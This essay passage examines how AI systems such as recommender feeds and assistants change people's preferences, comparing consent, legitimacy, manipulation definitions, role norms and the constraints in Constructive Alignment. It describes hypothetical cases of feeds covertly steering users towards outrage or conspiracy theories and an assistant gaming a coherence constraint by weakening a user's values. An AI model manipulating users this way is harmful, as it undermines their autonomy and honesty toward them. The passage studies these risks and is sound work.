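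If someone had asked Leo at the start whether he wanted to spend his evenings angry, he would presumably have said no. But Maya might also have said no to a year of music lessons. Her parents could agree for her, but then the test would permit any change parents want. If only Maya's agreement counted, the test would forbid much of education.

The test works better for adults who can say what influence they want. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that Meta could ask users how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answer into account. The paper acknowledges that platforms have a conflict of interest here, and that it may be wrong to respect some meta-preferences. For example, a man might want his feed to help him hate his neighbours more.

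Asking people a general question about influence would probably not be enough to learn which changes of preference they accept. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, and the paper lists this as the most disliked behaviour. Many of them wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. But people also attached exceptions to their preferences, such as no abusive language unless the user requests it. Someone who objects to a chatbot promoting political views may still want it to push her to exercise.

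Meta-preferences are malleable too, as Fred's were when his friend taught him never to forgive. After a year, Leo may believe that a decent citizen ought to be angry. His answer then would partly reflect what the feed has done to him, but holding him to his first answer would lock in a meta-preference instead of a preference. He could also refuse to let his calmer self decide. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and that a preference for calm, informed reflection is itself a meta-preference.

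### How the change came about

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate ones nor prevent the legitimate ones. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it describes how a government came to power or makes its decisions, not whether those decisions are good. She provisionally judges the legitimacy of a change by how far the person directs it, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

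In Ammann's example, a man suspects that jazz has something to offer him and spends weeks listening to it until he loves it. A woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to instil the taste in its members. Both end up with the same preference, so an objection to the cult has to be about its methods.

Maya must attend her lessons until the end of term, but she can refuse to practise, argue with the teacher and drop music next year. Leo can close the app at any time, but the feed learns what brings him back and he can't see how it is changing him, so he has little chance to redirect it. Being able to leave also protects him less once he no longer wants to. Ammann considers a similar case, in which a recommender gradually makes someone obsessed with jazz, and finds it neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

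Developers could apply this test without deciding whether a love of music is better than a taste for outrage. That is an advantage in politics, where few people want a company to decide which opinions are good. But a teacher who used equally open methods to instill contempt for foreigners would also pass the test.

Requiring that people can always change course would also exclude some changes they reasonably want. Someone who enters residential treatment for alcoholism may ask the staff to keep her there for a month, because she expects to want to leave. Ammann accepts that her criterion would sometimes rule out good results. For example, it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

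### Values a person cannot yet judge

The criteria of consent and self-direction are harder to apply when a person can't judge the change beforehand. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts deciding whether to take an umbrella with deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate. The umbrella decision depends on the chance of rain and how much you mind getting wet, but adopting a child may change what you care about.

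The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences such as becoming a parent transformative. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that someone without children can't know what being a parent will be like for her or how it will change what she values. Reading about parenthood can't substitute for the experience. She may judge the choice wise by her new values even if it looked foolish by her old ones. An assistant could ask for her consent before encouraging such a change, but her answer would not be fully informed.

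Agnes Callard is more optimistic that people can acquire new values rationally. In her account of aspiration, as Ammann summarises it, a person acts on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". For example, someone may go to concerts she can't yet enjoy because she senses that there is something in them to enjoy. Callard calls such reasons *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value the person can't yet fully appreciate. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, Callard sets out to explain how an aspirant can be the source of the person she becomes.

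This fits most of Maya's year. Once the first piece had caught her attention, she was working towards something she only half understood, with her teacher's help. Leo never suspected that outrage had value, and he never tried to learn to appreciate it. But Maya had no aspiration to help with until her teacher created the first hint of interest.

Aspirations are also easy to exploit because they are vague. Cult recruits often aspire to something like wisdom, and the cult decides what that means. If Alice told her assistant that she wanted to become more cultured, the assistant could also decide what that meant, and might choose whatever was easiest to provide.

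### Asking people afterwards

Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking users whether they approve of a change after it has happened. At thirty, Maya is grateful to her teacher, but this test would not distinguish her case from Leo's or Bob's. Leo is grateful to the feed, which he thinks opened his eyes, and Bob would say the same about the system that turned him into a conspiracy theorist.

Later approval is weak evidence that a change was acceptable. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of people approve after good influence and 90% approve after successful manipulation. Learning that someone approves then multiplies the odds that the influence was good by only 95/90, or about 1.06. Learning that someone disapproves halves the odds, because disapproval is half as common after good influence (5%) as after manipulation (10%). Developers should therefore give more weight to disapproval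 than to approval.

Developers could make approval more informative by first telling people how the change came about. Leo might feel differently about his anger if he saw a record of how the feed learned that angry posts kept him reading longer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) studies a related interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The paper uses the shift in people's beliefs to evaluate whether disclosure can counteract the influence.

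They could also ask people after some time away from the feed. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomised study, conducted before the 2018 US elections, in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Leo might therefore judge his anger differently after a month away. But we would need a reason beyond our own agreement to trust that judgment over the one he made while using the feed.

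Developers have the same difficulty when they retrain a system on people's latest answers. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests reweighting the data when people's moral preferences have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when their answers merely fluctuate. To choose between these methods, developers need to know why the answers changed, which they may not be able to work out from the answers alone. Neither method is designed for when the system itself has changed people's preferences illegitimately.

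### Defining manipulation

Another approach is to define manipulation and permit everything else. Carroll and colleagues find that existing definitions draw on four elements:

- *Incentive*: changing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
- *Intent*: the system behaves as if it had planned the effect of its actions on some objective, as opposed to producing it by chance.
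- *Covertness*: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off.

The table applies these elements to the two cases.

| Element | Maya's teacher | Leo's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Some, since keen pupils make her job easier | Yes, if his new tastes make him use the feed more |
| Intent | Yes, she plans her lessons to make pupils love music | Unclear without testing the system |
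| Covertness | Low, since Maya knows what music teachers hope for | High, since Leo doesn't know how the feed is changing him |
| Harm | Probably none | Probably, but people may disagree |

The teacher more clearly intends to change preferences than the feed does, so intent can't be what makes the feed worse. But intent helps separate a systematic pattern from an accident. One proposed test is whether a system behaves differently when its actions have different effects. Engineers could train the feed in a simulation where angry posts still held Leo's attention but no longer changed his later tastes. If this version showed him just as many angry posts, the change in his tastes was probably a side effect. If it showed him fewer, the original feed had probably learned to use that change.

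Covertness separates the cases better, and Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows but doesn't agree. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. By that definition, Leo's feed might not be manipulative, because he may know that the company wants his attention.

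Leo doesn't know how the feed affects him, and the engineers who built it may not know either. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to which kinds of ignorance make an influence covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Even a completely honest speaker can manipulate someone. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent crashes.

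Whether an influence is harmful depends partly on what would have happened without it, which requires choosing an inaction baseline. It also depends on what counts as being worse off. If Leo's town council really is corrupt, some of his anger may be justified, and a company that called it harmful would be taking sides in local politics. Some researchers avoid such judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that would include software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn.

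Definitions also matter in law. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques that a system uses "purposefully", so anyone enforcing it needs to define what purpose means for a machine. Carroll and colleagues also report a legal scholar's concern about personalised advertising. The usual test is whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable person, which is hard to apply when a company targets one person at a particular moment. The company may also produce so many versions that it can't monitor them all or recover them later.

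Developers can reduce the risk of manipulation without agreeing on how to define it. Carroll and colleagues recommend removing incentives to influence people harmfully and making systems less covert, even if neither incentives nor covertness is part of the definition. They expect much manipulative behaviour to come from incentives in training, and they argue that people who understand a system can better decide whether to use it.

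### Judging a system by its role

A teacher is supposed to change what her pupils care about, at least within her subject. If she used the same methods to convert them to her religion, many parents would object, even if the pupils were grateful. Whether influence is acceptable can therefore depend on what we expect of someone in that role, even when the methods are the same.

Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles. They argue that training already does this to some extent. When raters compare chatbot answers, developers usually ask them which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would personally like to receive. The ratings are evidence of what makes a good answer, though researchers often describe them as the raters' preferences.

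Tan and colleagues suggest several norms for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant doesn't presume to know exactly what a user wants, or assume that she wants the same things in different settings. When she faces a hard choice between options that may not be comparable, it helps her make an informed decision without claiming to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her hurt someone.

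These norms help distinguish the cases of Bob and Diana, which have identical numbers. Diana's system is a personal trainer, and encouraging reluctant people is part of a trainer's job. No comparable role would justify Bob's system in making him a conspiracy theorist.

A general-purpose assistant would have to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. Tan and colleagues say that such an assistant should let a person's values change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection and choice, and even through drift. Their proposal therefore depends on which changes are legitimate, a question on which they cite Ammann's work. The assistant's role can also be unclear. Within an hour, someone may use the same chatbot as a tutor, a search engine and a confidant, and the influence that suits a tutor may be wrong for a confidant.

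Tan and colleagues leave the detailed norms for society to decide, preferably through agreement among the people affected. They don't think developers should simply average everyone's judgements, because if most raters miss an antisemitic trope, a system trained on the average will reproduce it. One of their alternatives is to give more weight to the people a harm would affect most. They also acknowledge that many existing norms are oppressive. In a society that expects wives to obey their husbands, people might agree that a good assistant should encourage a wife to do so.

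*Constructive Alignment* makes a different criticism of a later proposal, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which would use detailed models of norms, roles and obligations across AI systems and institutions. It argues that the proposal describes what a coherent result would look like but gives no method for training a system to produce it.

### Regulating how preferences change

*Constructive Alignment* treats a person's changing preferences as something to regulate. It describes them as layered, from short-term wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. All the layers can change, and people form them partly through interactions with others and with technology. The system tries to increase its best estimate of the person's well-being, but may use only policies that meet five constraints.

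The paper calls these constraints meta-preferences, although developers would set them, whereas Franklin and colleagues use the term for what a person herself wants to prefer. One constraint is the limit on influence described earlier. The others are:

- *Inner coherence*: the conflict between layers, added up over time, must stay below a limit.
- *Reflective endorsement*: the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end, must stay below a limit.
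- *Epistemic integrity*: the system must not be likely to increase the factual errors behind her preferences.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

The paper writes the coherence constraint as

sum over all steps t of γᵗ × D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how much the layers disagree in situation sₜ, γ sets the weight given to later conflict, and ε is the limit on the total. Suppose Alice's short-term wants favour a burger at 90% of meals and her values favour one at only 10%. If D is the gap between these figures and γ is 1, the total over 100 meals is 80. To meet a limit of 40, an assistant could reduce her cravings until they favour a burger at 50% of meals. But it could also weaken her commitment to her health until her values favour a burger at 50% of meals, which gives the same total.

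The later Alice might well endorse having worried less about her health, so reflective endorsement would not rule out the change. Epistemic integrity wouldn't either, if the assistant distracted and soothed her without giving her any false beliefs. The empowerment constraint would have little force if the assistant were confident about what she wanted. The remaining criterion, the limit on influence, might prevent the change if it were strict enough, but it would then also restrict an assistant that helped her learn to love vegetables.

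Epistemic integrity handles Bob's case better. The model tracks beliefs separately from preferences, so if the conspiracy theories are false, the system must not spread them, however much Bob would come to enjoy them. It can still encourage Diana to exercise, because it can do so without misleading her. But the constraint is very strict if applied literally. It forbids any step that raises the expected error in any factual belief that influences the person's preferences. A science teacher who begins with a simplified picture of the atom could break this rule, even if her pupils understood atoms better by the end of the year.

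The model is also useful because it separates what an algorithm chooses from how developers design the interaction around it. Leo's anger may come partly from the posts the feed selects and partly from endless scrolling and a button that lets him share posts without reading them. Retraining the feed would address only the posts it selects.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves developers to decide how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict and factual error, and where to set the limits. The paper describes its five constraints as one possible set, each reflecting a choice about values. It also proposes stronger requirements for systems with more influence, which seems sensible, since an assistant that someone talks to for years needs closer regulation than a route planner.

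### Norms can change too

Norms about what AI systems may do are also malleable. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) takes up a list of the ways a society's values can change, which the philosopher Nicholas Rescher made more than fifty years earlier. A society can acquire new values or abandon old ones, rank them differently, apply them to new things, or change the standard for meeting them. For instance, people may value a prompt reply as much as their grandparents did but expect it within minutes instead of weeks.

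AI systems may already be changing the norms that people would use to judge them. In the Google DeepMind study described earlier, participants became more accepting of sharing intimate information with a chatbot. The study could not establish that using a chatbot caused the change. If it did, developers who regularly asked the public what a good assistant should do would get more permissive answers partly because people had used their products. Developers could avoid this by always using the norms recorded at an early date, but that would also preserve any prejudices of that time.

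It is probably harder for a system to change a norm to suit itself than to change one user's preferences. If developers train the system using written norms, persuading one user to accept something won't change the standard the system must meet. Changing a norm also usually takes many people and a long time, and those who disagree can object in public. When an assistant changes what Alice wants, she no longer has the preferences that would have made her object. When a society's norm changes, some people still remember the old one and can argue for it, although there may be fewer of them if everyone uses the same assistant.
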